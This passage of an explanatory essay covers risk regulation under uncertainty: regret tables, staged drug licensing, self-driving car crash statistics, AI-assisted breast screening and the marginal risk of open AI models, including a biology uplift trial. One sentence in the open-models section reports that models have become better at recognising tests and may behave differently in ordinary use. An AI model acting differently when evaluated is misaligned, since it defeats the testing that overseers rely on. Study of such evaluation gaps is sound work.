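An unwanted extra option can change the ranking, as in the example of the factory's solvents. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme of subsidies to put the microbes on every field within a year, with payoffs of 400, 0 and −600. Its largest regret is 600, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best result in the benign future to 400, which increases the regret of the other options in that future. The largest regret is now 300 for approval, 320 for staged release and 400 for the ban, so approval moves into first place.

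Adding a future can have the same effect. Suppose the crash programme is not an option, but fertiliser might suddenly become scarce. In that future, the microbes are worth 500 if every farm has them, 250 if only some do and nothing under a ban. The largest regret is then 250 for staged release and still 200 for approval, so approval wins again.

Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can give too much weight to an unlikely but extreme event. They also warn that participants can manipulate it, and that a view held by one person can count as much as a view held by a hundred. They prefer to use regret to guide discussion and to report the futures in which the chosen option fails, rather than automatically choose the option with the least regret.

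Somebody still has to decide whether the fertiliser shortage belongs on the list, and leaving it out as too far-fetched means making a rough judgement of its probability. This supports an objection by the philosopher Dominic Roser. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises his argument that policymakers almost always have some subjective probabilities and should use even weak ones if they are the best available. He concludes that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference.

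Roser is probably right that people cannot avoid such judgements entirely. But a single person with a rough guess is in a different position from a committee whose members have conflicting interests. STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* points out that interested parties have strong incentives to choose assumptions that produce the number they want. If the committee must first agree on the probability that the microbes are harmful, its members will argue about that number because they know it will decide the outcome.

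Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the decision. In the original example, staged release has a higher average payoff than approval whenever the probability of the harmful future is above about 11%, and a higher one than the ban whenever it is below about 57%. This holds however people divide the remaining probability between the benign and mixed futures. A manufacturer who puts the chance of harm at 15% and a campaigner who puts it at 50% can therefore both support staged release without settling their dispute.

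### Rules that are built to change

Staged release is advantageous only if the regulator looks at the results and acts on them. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use the term planned adaptation for policies that the authority commits in advance to reconsidering, and for which somebody makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence in time for that review. Planned adaptive regulation applies this to rules by including provisions for revision from the start.

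American presidents of both parties had told agencies to review old rules, but McCray and colleagues found that this usually had little effect. They identified 32 initiatives for revising US federal policies, mostly on health, safety and the environment, and excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the reviews had taken place or had changed anything important. In some of the others, agencies changed rules without collecting evidence. The highway safety agency published studies of how its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule that it had revised as a result.

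Only five initiatives met both conditions. They concerned air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The air pollution programme was the most developed. Since 1980 the law has required the EPA to review its limits for six pollutants every five years. The agency often missed the deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued. But Congress paid for ten years of research on airborne particles, timed to inform the reviews. Regulators at first worried about visible black smoke. As evidence grew that smaller particles do more harm, they changed the standard to cover particles below 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those below 2.5.

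In all five programmes, one group assesses the evidence and another changes the rules. Accident investigators, for example, work independently of the agency that certifies aircraft. Congress separated them in 1975, after cargo doors had failed on some DC-10 airliners and critics accused the agency, the manufacturer and the White House of resisting the investigators' recommendations. An agency may be reluctant to find that it was wrong to approve an aircraft, and the separation makes it harder for the agency to influence the findings.

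### Medicines in stages

Drug regulators traditionally made one large decision, whether to approve a drug. A company tested the drug on a fairly small and healthy group of volunteers, and if the regulator approved it, doctors could prescribe it to anyone. The regulator then relied mainly on doctors to report side effects. McCray and colleagues call the US version a weak form of planned adaptation, because a busy doctor had to suspect the drug, doubt their own choice of treatment and find time to file a report.

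Staged licensing, also called adaptive licensing, replaces a single approval decision with several. As Oye explains in *Lessons of the Past* (2016), the regulator conditionally approves a drug earlier than usual, but only for patients whose likely benefit justifies the risk. It then uses registries and electronic health records to follow those patients, and adjusts the licence and the instructions for use accordingly. Morgan and colleagues report that IRGC's advisers worked on this idea with the European Medicines Agency and drew on it for synthetic biology.

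A plan for an imaginary drug shows what such a licence needs:

- **Data collection:** Every patient enters a registry, and the company continues a controlled trial. The first licence covers 2,000 patients who have no other treatment.
- **A trigger:** The regulator suspends the licence if more than one patient in 500 suffers serious liver damage.
- **A review date:** The licence expires after two years unless the regulator has examined the results and renewed it.

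The size and length of the first stage limit what the regulator can learn. If none of the 2,000 patients suffers liver damage, a statistical rule of thumb puts the true rate below about 3 in 2,000, with 95% confidence, which is enough to rule out a rate of one in 500. But if the drug damages the liver of one patient in 10,000, there is only about an 18% chance of seeing even one case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 patients, and the release would no longer be small. The two-year review would also miss any harm that takes five years to appear.

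Monitoring needs funding long after the excitement about a new product has passed. The nutrition programmes lost their regular funding, so their scientists could do reviews only when they found sponsors. Officials also told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered writing new rules, let alone reconsidering old ones.

Changeable rules also have drawbacks. A company may hesitate to build a factory for a drug whose licence could expire in two years, or may charge more to cover the risk. People may put off complying with a strict rule if they expect the regulator to relax it soon, and a regulator that keeps changing its rules can look weak. McCray and colleagues suspect that many companies prefer a poor but stable rule to one that keeps changing. They suggest reserving planned adaptation for cases with large factual uncertainties or very high stakes.

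A rule can also be slow to change even when the law allows the change. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration gave early approval to Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, on condition that its maker complete another trial. In 2019 the company reported that the trial had found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 while the company contested its withdrawal. Had the approval expired automatically, the burden of delay would have fallen on the company. But automatic expiry might also deprive patients of a drug that works if its trial is running late.

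### When harm cannot be undone

Learning by doing requires that the harm appear while the release is still small, that someone can trace it to the product, and that the regulator can then stop it. Microbes multiply, so the last condition could easily fail. Suppose that in the harmful future they spread from the first few farms before the first review and nobody can remove them from the soil. Staged release then costs €200 million in that future, just as approval does:

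| Option | Benign | Mixed | Harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 100 (0) | 20 (20) | −200 (200) | 200 |
| Staged release | 80 (20) | 40 (0) | −200 (200) | 200 |
| Ban | 0 (100) | 0 (40) | 0 (0) | **100** |

The ban now has the lowest maximum regret. The participants' disagreement about probabilities also matters again. Staged release still has a higher average payoff than the ban if the probability of the harmful future is below about 17%, but the ban does better if it is above about 29%. The manufacturer, who says 15%, and the campaigner, who says 50%, therefore no longer agree on which option is better.

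The fourth step of robust decision making is to improve the options. The regulator could require a trial in a sealed greenhouse before any farm uses the microbes. If this option had payoffs of 60, 30 and −10, its largest regret would be 40 and it would beat the ban. But these payoffs assume that the trial reveals the danger. If the microbes harm only soil organisms that are missing from the greenhouse, the trial will miss the harm and the regulator will go on to the irreversible step with false confidence.

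This problem is especially hard to avoid with gene drives. SYNENERGENE's *Adaptive Biosafety Assessment as a Learning Process* (2017) reports the views of experts from a small workshop and interviews for a European project. Biologists normally relax the containment of a modified organism gradually, as they gain confidence in it. Some experts doubted this would work for an organism designed to spread, and participants asked what would happen if a single escape were fatal. Others thought careful tests in containment, followed by a gradual release, would still be enough. Researchers have proposed drives that stop spreading after a limited distance, but the report describes the effectiveness of such measures as unknown.

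Economists can include irreversibility in the calculation. In a 1974 article quoted in *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be reduced to allow for the options it removes. Suppose an irreversible release of microbes gains 100 if they are safe and loses 200 if they are not, and the chance of harm is 30%. Releasing them now has an average payoff of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, which is better than never releasing them. But suppose a one-year test would show whether they are safe and reduce the gain from 100 to 85. The regulator could then cancel the release if the result was bad, so waiting has an average payoff of 0.7 × 85 = 59.5, which is 49.5 more than releasing them now.

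Waiting is worth so much here only because the test is conclusive. If a year passes and nobody learns anything, the delay just reduces the average payoff. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die before a useful medicine reaches them. An authority deciding whether to wait has to ask which losses it could still repair later and whether the delay would produce knowledge.

Some effects become hard to reverse for economic reasons. Once most farms rely on the microbes, fertiliser factories may close, and a regulator who finds a problem might have to choose between damaged soil and a poor harvest. Stirling cites keyboard layout and nuclear reactor design as cases where an early choice can crowd out alternatives. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) see a similar danger with AI. They warn in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that intervention may come too late if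 it waits for a proper understanding of the effects.

### What comparison can cancel

Comparison, which Linkov and colleagues recommend when data are scarce, helps most when the new product and the old one have the same unknowns. Suppose a new fertiliser and the current one both wash into rivers, and the damage depends on unpredictable rainfall. Both do the same harm in the same rainfall, somewhere between 10 and 50 units. Manufacturing the current fertiliser does another 8 units of harm, and manufacturing the new one does between 0 and 5. The new one is therefore less harmful in every case, even though its total harm could be anywhere from 10 to 55 units.

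In that example, the unknown adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison. An unknown can also multiply both sides by the same factor. If workers use two solvents in the same way, for example, their unknown exposure scales the risk of both equally. The regulator can still say which solvent is safer, but not whether the difference in risk justifies a higher price.

Comparing two products does not remove an uncertainty that only the new one has. The nitrogen microbes might pass their genes to other bacteria, which fertiliser cannot do. If this could cause anything from 0 to 100 units of harm, knowing the exact harm from fertiliser would not show which product is worse. The regulator would still learn from the comparison to investigate the gene transfer rather than the rainfall, which is an uncertainty for both products.

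Some organisms lack even a suitable comparison. Assessors usually judge a modified organism by how it differs from a familiar one. The experts consulted by SYNENERGENE thought this still worked for most current applications, but it becomes difficult when biologists build organisms with many altered genes or with artificial forms of DNA. A more novel technology is likely to share fewer of its unknowns with other technologies, so comparison tends to be least informative for the technologies that also have the fewest measurements.

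### When experts are wrong together

Experts can supply estimates for the unknowns that remain, and averaging their answers removes some of their individual mistakes. It does not remove a mistake that they all make. If each of n experts typically misses the truth by σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Suppose 34 experts, the number who rated the four synthetic-biology products, each miss by about 2 points on a 0-to-9 scale. If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), their average misses by about 0.34 points. If the correlation is 0.3, it misses by about 1.13 points. Asking 1,000 experts would reduce this only to 1.10, because nearly all of the remaining error is shared.

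Experts are likely to share errors because they read the same journals, use the same models and learn from the same past cases. In Cumbria, consulting more scientists who assumed clay soils would not have corrected the three-week forecast for the sheep restrictions. Anonymous answers in a Delphi study can also rest on a shared assumption. Lempert and colleagues add that experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, so asking them how confident they are is only a partial safeguard.

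It is more promising to ask experts to suggest possible futures and explain what could go wrong. In 1893 an American press association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One expected most businesses to communicate electrically, while another thought people would need to work only three hours a day. Nobody could have known whom to believe, and averaging their predictions would have made no sense. But a planner who tested a decision against all the predictions would have considered at least one future with something like modern telecommunications.

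Stirling also proposes that expert committees report their disagreements and the reasons for them. He points to the Bank of England's committee on interest rates, which publishes its members' differing recommendations and still reaches a decision. If a committee reports that a lone ecologist suspects the microbes could spread through groundwater, the regulator can add that future to the list and check whether staged release would still work.

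## Is it enough for AI to be safer than the people it replaces?

Comparison is easiest when an AI system takes over a job from people and somebody has recorded how well they do it. Driving is the obvious case, because police forces and insurers have counted human crashes for decades. IRGC discussed self-driving cars at a conference in London in January 2016.

The conference report, which Morgan and colleagues quote, suggested allowing the cars on the road when they are "just somewhat safer than human drivers", perhaps with the worst drivers as the first users. It added that regulators could arguably allow them earlier, before they match the safer human drivers, because cars in use would improve faster and soon become safer than people. While regulators waited for perfect cars, human drivers would go on causing deaths.

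This is the looser kind of comparative test. It would put extra risk on people who share the road with the first self-driving cars, while the faster learning it allows would mostly help people who use the roads years later.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safer?

To apply IRGC's suggestion, a regulator has to know how safe the cars are. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show this. Their baseline was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

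Let F be the chance of a death in one mile. The chance of driving a mile without a death is then 1 − F, and if the miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, the test has to be so long that a car with rate F would have only a 5% chance of finishing it without a death:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − F)

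With F = 0.0000000109, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Less serious events are more common, so they need fewer miles:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
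| The rate is 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A car that really is 20% safer would have an 80% chance of passing the test in the second row. The test in the first row is shorter but would reject many safe cars. A car twice as safe as the average human driver would have about a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

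The human rate also changes. Kalra and Paddock noted that it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994 and might keep falling. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that it has instead stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. If people drove worse and the rate rose to 1.4, a car could pass the failure-free test sooner, after only 214 million miles.

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the distance in the calculation, but it does not complete the test, because at least one crash involving a Waymo has been fatal. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of one, fell into the road and died after another car struck him, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human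 rate also includes deaths that the driver could not have prevented. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Waymo also collected most of these miles while carrying passengers, after regulators had allowed it on the roads. Kalra and Paddock had expected that no company could drive far enough beforehand to demonstrate safety, so they recommended simulations, pilot studies and planned adaptive regulation.

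### How many lives could early admission save?

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates yearly road deaths with and without self-driving cars. Users enter their own assumptions about how fast the cars spread and improve, whether owners can upgrade old ones, how much more people will drive and how much safer ordinary cars will become, since the model does not predict these.

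The researchers compared three policies, which allowed autonomous cars on the road once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They ran the model through 500 possible futures, as in robust decision making. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that the 10% policy saved more lives than the other two in nearly all conditions over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years.

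RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures in detail. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of driving by 2060. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040, account for 80% of driving within 30 years and save 580,000 lives.

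A rough calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year if they did all the driving. Cars that are 10% safer and do a tenth of the driving would save 400 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and do 80% of it would save 28,800. Early admission therefore saves few lives at first. Most of its benefit comes from reaching the larger savings earlier, which assumes that cars admitted early will spread and improve sooner.

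By the same figures, if a public backlash after a terrible crash in the early years delayed the later stage by five years, 144,000 more people would die, as many as the early cars would save in 360 years. Kalra told RAND that a backlash could stop the industry and that the right time to allow the cars on the road is probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later. Waymo kept expanding, so the damage to the industry was limited.

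None of the three policies allowed cars worse than the average driver, so the results do not support IRGC's bolder suggestion. Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work, which was peer reviewed.

### What do the crash records show?

Most published comparisons come from Waymo. One is a study of insurance claims that Waymo conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises it. Another is a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, led by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano. The main independent study is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. IIHS announced it in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash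 less often than people* (2026).

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo and Swiss Re, 2024 | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians |
| IIHS, July 2026 | about 50 million | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, 81% fewer injury crashes |
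| Waymo's own data, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |

Companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police, so IIHS could not simply count crashes. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that the researchers read 736 reports from all companies and kept the 22% that a human driver would probably have reported. This left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos.

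TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's robotaxis, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. At the human rate, the robotaxis would have had about 203 crashes. The researchers would have had to misjudge well over a hundred reports to eliminate the difference.

The result may not apply to other companies. Only Waymo gave IIHS its mileage, so nobody could calculate a crash rate for Cruise, which had 50 of the crashes, or for Amazon's Zoox, which had 10. A company with a poor record has little reason to volunteer its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all driverless operators, but this method cannot show how often their cars crash.

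The record also weakens one argument for admitting cars early. Waymo reached its 68% lead with about 50 million driverless miles, while Americans drive some 3 trillion miles a year. A small fleet, helped by simulation and supervised testing, was enough to produce a car far better than the 10% threshold. Regulators may therefore be able to demand a large margin of safety without waiting decades, at least for taxis in cities their makers have mapped in detail.

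### Which human drivers should count?

Human crash rates vary from place to place. In an earlier edition of its data, Waymo put the human rate at 7.91 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.04 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 0.88, which is 89% below the local human rate but only 57% below the human rate in Phoenix. A national average would therefore be misleading, and both Waymo and IIHS used local figures.

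Even local figures can differ. IIHS found that Waymo had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. The two analyses count different things, since IIHS's figure includes crashes without injuries. Streetsblog USA (2026) adds that inconsistent reporting to the police may explain the weaker result in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

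The average driver is also a lenient standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Without those crashes, the human death rate would fall from 1.09 to about 0.64, ignoring the relatively few miles that drunk people drive. A car would then need about 466 million failure-free miles to pass the test.

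Streetsblog USA calls the human driver a "way too low" bar. The criticism is fair if regulators have other ways to make driving safer. The comparison could then include ordinary cars that won't start for a drunk driver, and better bus services. The insurance study did some of this by comparing Waymo with the newest human-driven cars, many of which brake automatically. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

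Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. If 40% of their miles were empty, 68% fewer crashes per mile would mean only about 47% fewer crashes per mile of passenger travel. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and their own car, which makes few empty trips, would care about the second figure.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

Studies of self-driving cars have to compare them with people driving on other trips. Medical researchers can assign people at random to two groups, which then differ only by chance. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly divided about 106,000 women who attended breast screening in 2021 and 2022 into two groups. For one group, two radiologists read every X-ray, as is usual in Sweden. For the other, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Two radiologists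 read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

In 2025 the researchers reported that screening had found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, and false alarms were about as common in both groups. But more detections are not always better, because screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm.

The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are found between screenings because the last screening missed them or because they grew quickly. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, Jessie Gommers, Lång and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. That is 12% fewer, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

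The researchers had decided in advance that the AI method would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, and it passed. They did not show that it leads to fewer interval cancers. The 20% margin is a value judgement of the kind IRGC proposed for cars. It would have allowed about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women in exchange for almost halving the number of readings by radiologists.

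MASAI tested a team of people and software, since a radiologist still read every image. It used one product in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, and it did not measure deaths. The baseline would differ in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each image. Even so, it is a cleaner comparison than any yet made between driverless cars and human drivers. A taxi app that offers both human-driven and driverless cars could run a similar trial by assigning willing passengers at random.

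### Do people ask too much of machines?

IRGC's conference report noted a "cultural aversion" to letting machines make mistakes. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road safety offices, similarly complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting" human drivers' record (*New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*).

Experiments support him. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Peng Liu and colleagues surveyed people in China in 2019 and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them. Waymo's cars are more than five times as safe by the company's own count of injury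 crashes, and about three times as safe by IIHS's count of police-reportable crashes.

If regulators followed such surveys, they might keep out cars that would save lives. People's stated demands may also soften with experience. Passengers were already taking 250,000 Waymo rides a week by April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. But pedestrians and cyclists, unlike those passengers, did not choose to be around the cars, and it is reasonable to demand more safety when someone else imposes the risk.

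There is also good reason to worry more about a machine's mistake than a person's. If a driverless car runs a red light, every car with the same software might do it under the same conditions, whereas a person running one doesn't make other drivers more likely to do the same.

### When every car makes the same mistake

In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix misjudged the path of a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and hit it. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same truck. Nobody was hurt. Waymo updated the software in its whole fleet and recalled 444 cars. In May 2026 it paused its freeway service in several cities because of problems around construction sites.

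A crash record may not reveal the risk of a much larger failure. Suppose a national driverless fleet causes 8,000 deaths in an ordinary year, while human drivers would have caused 40,000. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a faulty update or a cyberattack kills 100,000 people at once. The fleet would average about 9,000 deaths a year, still far fewer than human drivers would cause. But it would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without the disaster, and its record would then look the same as that of a fleet with no such weakness.

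The 275-million-mile calculation also assumes that each mile is a separate trial. This assumption fails if the cars share a fault, or if a major software update changes how they drive. Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software, so the miles driven on older versions are weaker evidence about the current one.

Defenders of driverless cars can answer that shared software also lets a company correct every car at once, while a human driver who learns from a crash cannot pass the lesson on to millions of others. A company can limit the danger by sending each update to a few cars first. Regulators can also approve the cars in stages. In 2017, according to Carnegie Mellon University, the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London proposed a process modelled on drug trials, starting with simulations and moving on to limited use on real roads. San Francisco's transport authority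 suggests in its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* that a regulator should also be able to return a company to an earlier stage.

Expanding a fleet in stages can expose faults that appear when the fleet is small, such as confusion about towed trucks, but not a security flaw that an attacker saves until the fleet is large. To guard against such an attack, a regulator could limit how much of a city's traffic depends on one company's software and require cars to stop safely when they lose their connection. These precautions matter little for a few thousand taxis but a great deal for a fleet that does most of the driving, so being safer on average may be enough at the first stage but not at the last.

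Another safeguard is to let people take over when the software fails, but they may lose the skill. In 2025 researchers in Poland reported that doctors who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel became worse at finding them without it. The share of unaided examinations that found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused part of the decline, but it suggests that the human performance that AI is compared with can get worse once people rely on AI.

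### Who is harmed?

An AI system can reduce the average risk and still leave some groups worse off. Waymo's data, as summarised by Clubic, are reassuring for the groups it reports, with 93% fewer injury crashes for pedestrians than with human drivers, 86% fewer for cyclists and 82% fewer for motorcyclists. But pedestrians include children and wheelchair users, whom a car's sensors may be worse at recognising. When Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detection systems from academic research in 2023, the systems missed children considerably more often than adults. Commercial cars use different systems and more sensors, so they may not have the same weakness, but the finding is a reason to ask companies for results by age and disability. Such crashes are so rare that it may take years to collect enough data to draw conclusions.

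Breast screening has a similar gap. The MASAI researchers did not record the women's ethnicity, so the trial cannot show whether the software works equally well for every group.

Careful drivers can also be worse off in a self-driving car that is safer than the average driver. Suppose a woman's risk of a crash is 60% below average because she never drinks or speeds. If she switches to a car that is 50% safer than the average driver, her risk rises by a quarter. She can avoid this by continuing to drive, if the law still allows it and she knows how safe a driver she is. Most people believe they drive better than average, and Azim Shariff and colleagues found in 2021 that this belief is one reason they demand so much safety from self-driving cars.

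IRGC's idea of starting with the worst drivers would give self-driving cars first to the people with the most to gain. A court could, for instance, let someone convicted of drunk driving travel only in a self-driving car for a year. Even a car only as safe as the average driver would then protect the offender and everyone else on the road.

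## What should a general-purpose AI model be compared with?

A driverless taxi replaces a human driver, but a general-purpose AI model can do many jobs. The same model may help a student with homework, advise a patient about a rash, write part of a company's software or help someone break into that company's computers. Linkov and colleagues would have assessors compare one application at a time with its alternatives, which for the patient might be a doctor, a website or no advice at all. A developer can train its model to refuse some requests, but it releases the model for all the remaining uses at once, including some nobody has thought of.

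### Four baselines

The choice of baseline is hardest when people misuse a model on purpose. Suppose 1,000 amateurs try to break into a small company's network, and 60 of them succeed with the help of a new model. In this invented example, the model's contribution depends on what they would otherwise have used:

| Baseline | Successes without the new model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 20 | +40 |
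| Internet search, including AI-written summaries | 30 | +30 |
| Models already released | 50 | +10 |
| A competitor's next model | 65 | −5 |

A government deciding how much to spend on computer security needs a comparison with no AI, because it shows how much AI as a whole has increased the danger. The comparison with internet search matters for people who have never used a chatbot. A developer deciding whether to release the model this month would compare it with the models already available. Using a competitor's next model as the baseline requires a forecast, which may be wrong about both the model and its release date.

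The −5 in the last row is misleading because a new AI model does not remove its rival from the market, whereas a factory that changes its solvent stops using the old one. The amateurs will use whichever model helps them most. The new model adds 10 successes until the competitor's model is released. After that, 65 of the amateurs will succeed whether or not the new model exists.

A careful developer can reduce accidents by attracting users from a less reliable rival. If the new model gives wrong medical advice half as often as its rival, every patient who switches to it is safer. The developer can hardly reduce misuse in this way, because criminals have no reason to switch to a model that refuses to help them.

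In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI developer Anthropic, uses a broader baseline, a world in which his company did not exist. He writes that Anthropic meant to reduce the overall risk from AI compared with that world. He expects other companies to copy its safety practices, but concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so the comparison depends on a judgement about which effect is larger.

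### Marginal risk and open models

Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond what the baseline already poses. The idea has been central to the debate about open models. Developers of these models publish the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the model. The developer cannot monitor what people do with their copies or take them back.

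Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for analysing the marginal risk of such models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists its six steps. An invented case of telephone fraud shows what each would involve:

1. **Specify the threat.** A fraudster imitates a grandchild's voice and asks a grandparent for money.
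2. **Analyse the existing risk without open models.** Fraudsters already make such calls, using their own voices or commercial software.
3. **Analyse the existing defences.** Banks delay unusual transfers, and families can hang up and call back.
4. **Present evidence of the marginal risk.** The analyst looks for signs that open models lead to more calls, or more convincing ones.
5. **Consider how hard it is to defend against the added risk.** A delay at the bank works equally well whichever software produced the voice.
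6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analyst may have had to guess how many fraudsters would run a model on their own computers.

Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research could not establish the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add to that of existing technologies, for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that studies disagreed partly because each covered only some of the steps needed to assess marginal risk and made different assumptions. If researchers show that a model gives dangerous advice, for example, they still have to check whether people could have found the same advice with a search engine.

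The proceedings mention closed models and earlier technologies as possible baselines for an open model. A fair comparison with a closed model has to include its safeguards. An equally capable open model could still add considerable risk if the closed model refuses most dangerous requests and its developer bans users who persist.

Two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still says that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines. It accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain. It reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models more capable than the best closed ones.

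The same framework warns against relying on a comparison made only at release. People can train an open model further and weaken its protections. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. The proposed remedy is "explicit delta evaluation triggers", which would presumably require new tests once a model has changed by a certain amount. If an open model gives a worrying result, however, people can only respond by improving their defences, because copies of the model are already in circulation.

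### A randomised trial against the internet

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested one of these baselines in a biology laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that require skills useful both for medicine and for making biological weapons.

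One group of 76 people could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The assessors did not know which group each result came from.

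The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about three quarters or increasing it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

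The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. In planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it, while experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A regulator therefore cannot rule out, on this evidence, that AI doubles the danger.

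Other results suggest that AI helped a little. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. On one core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers also combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

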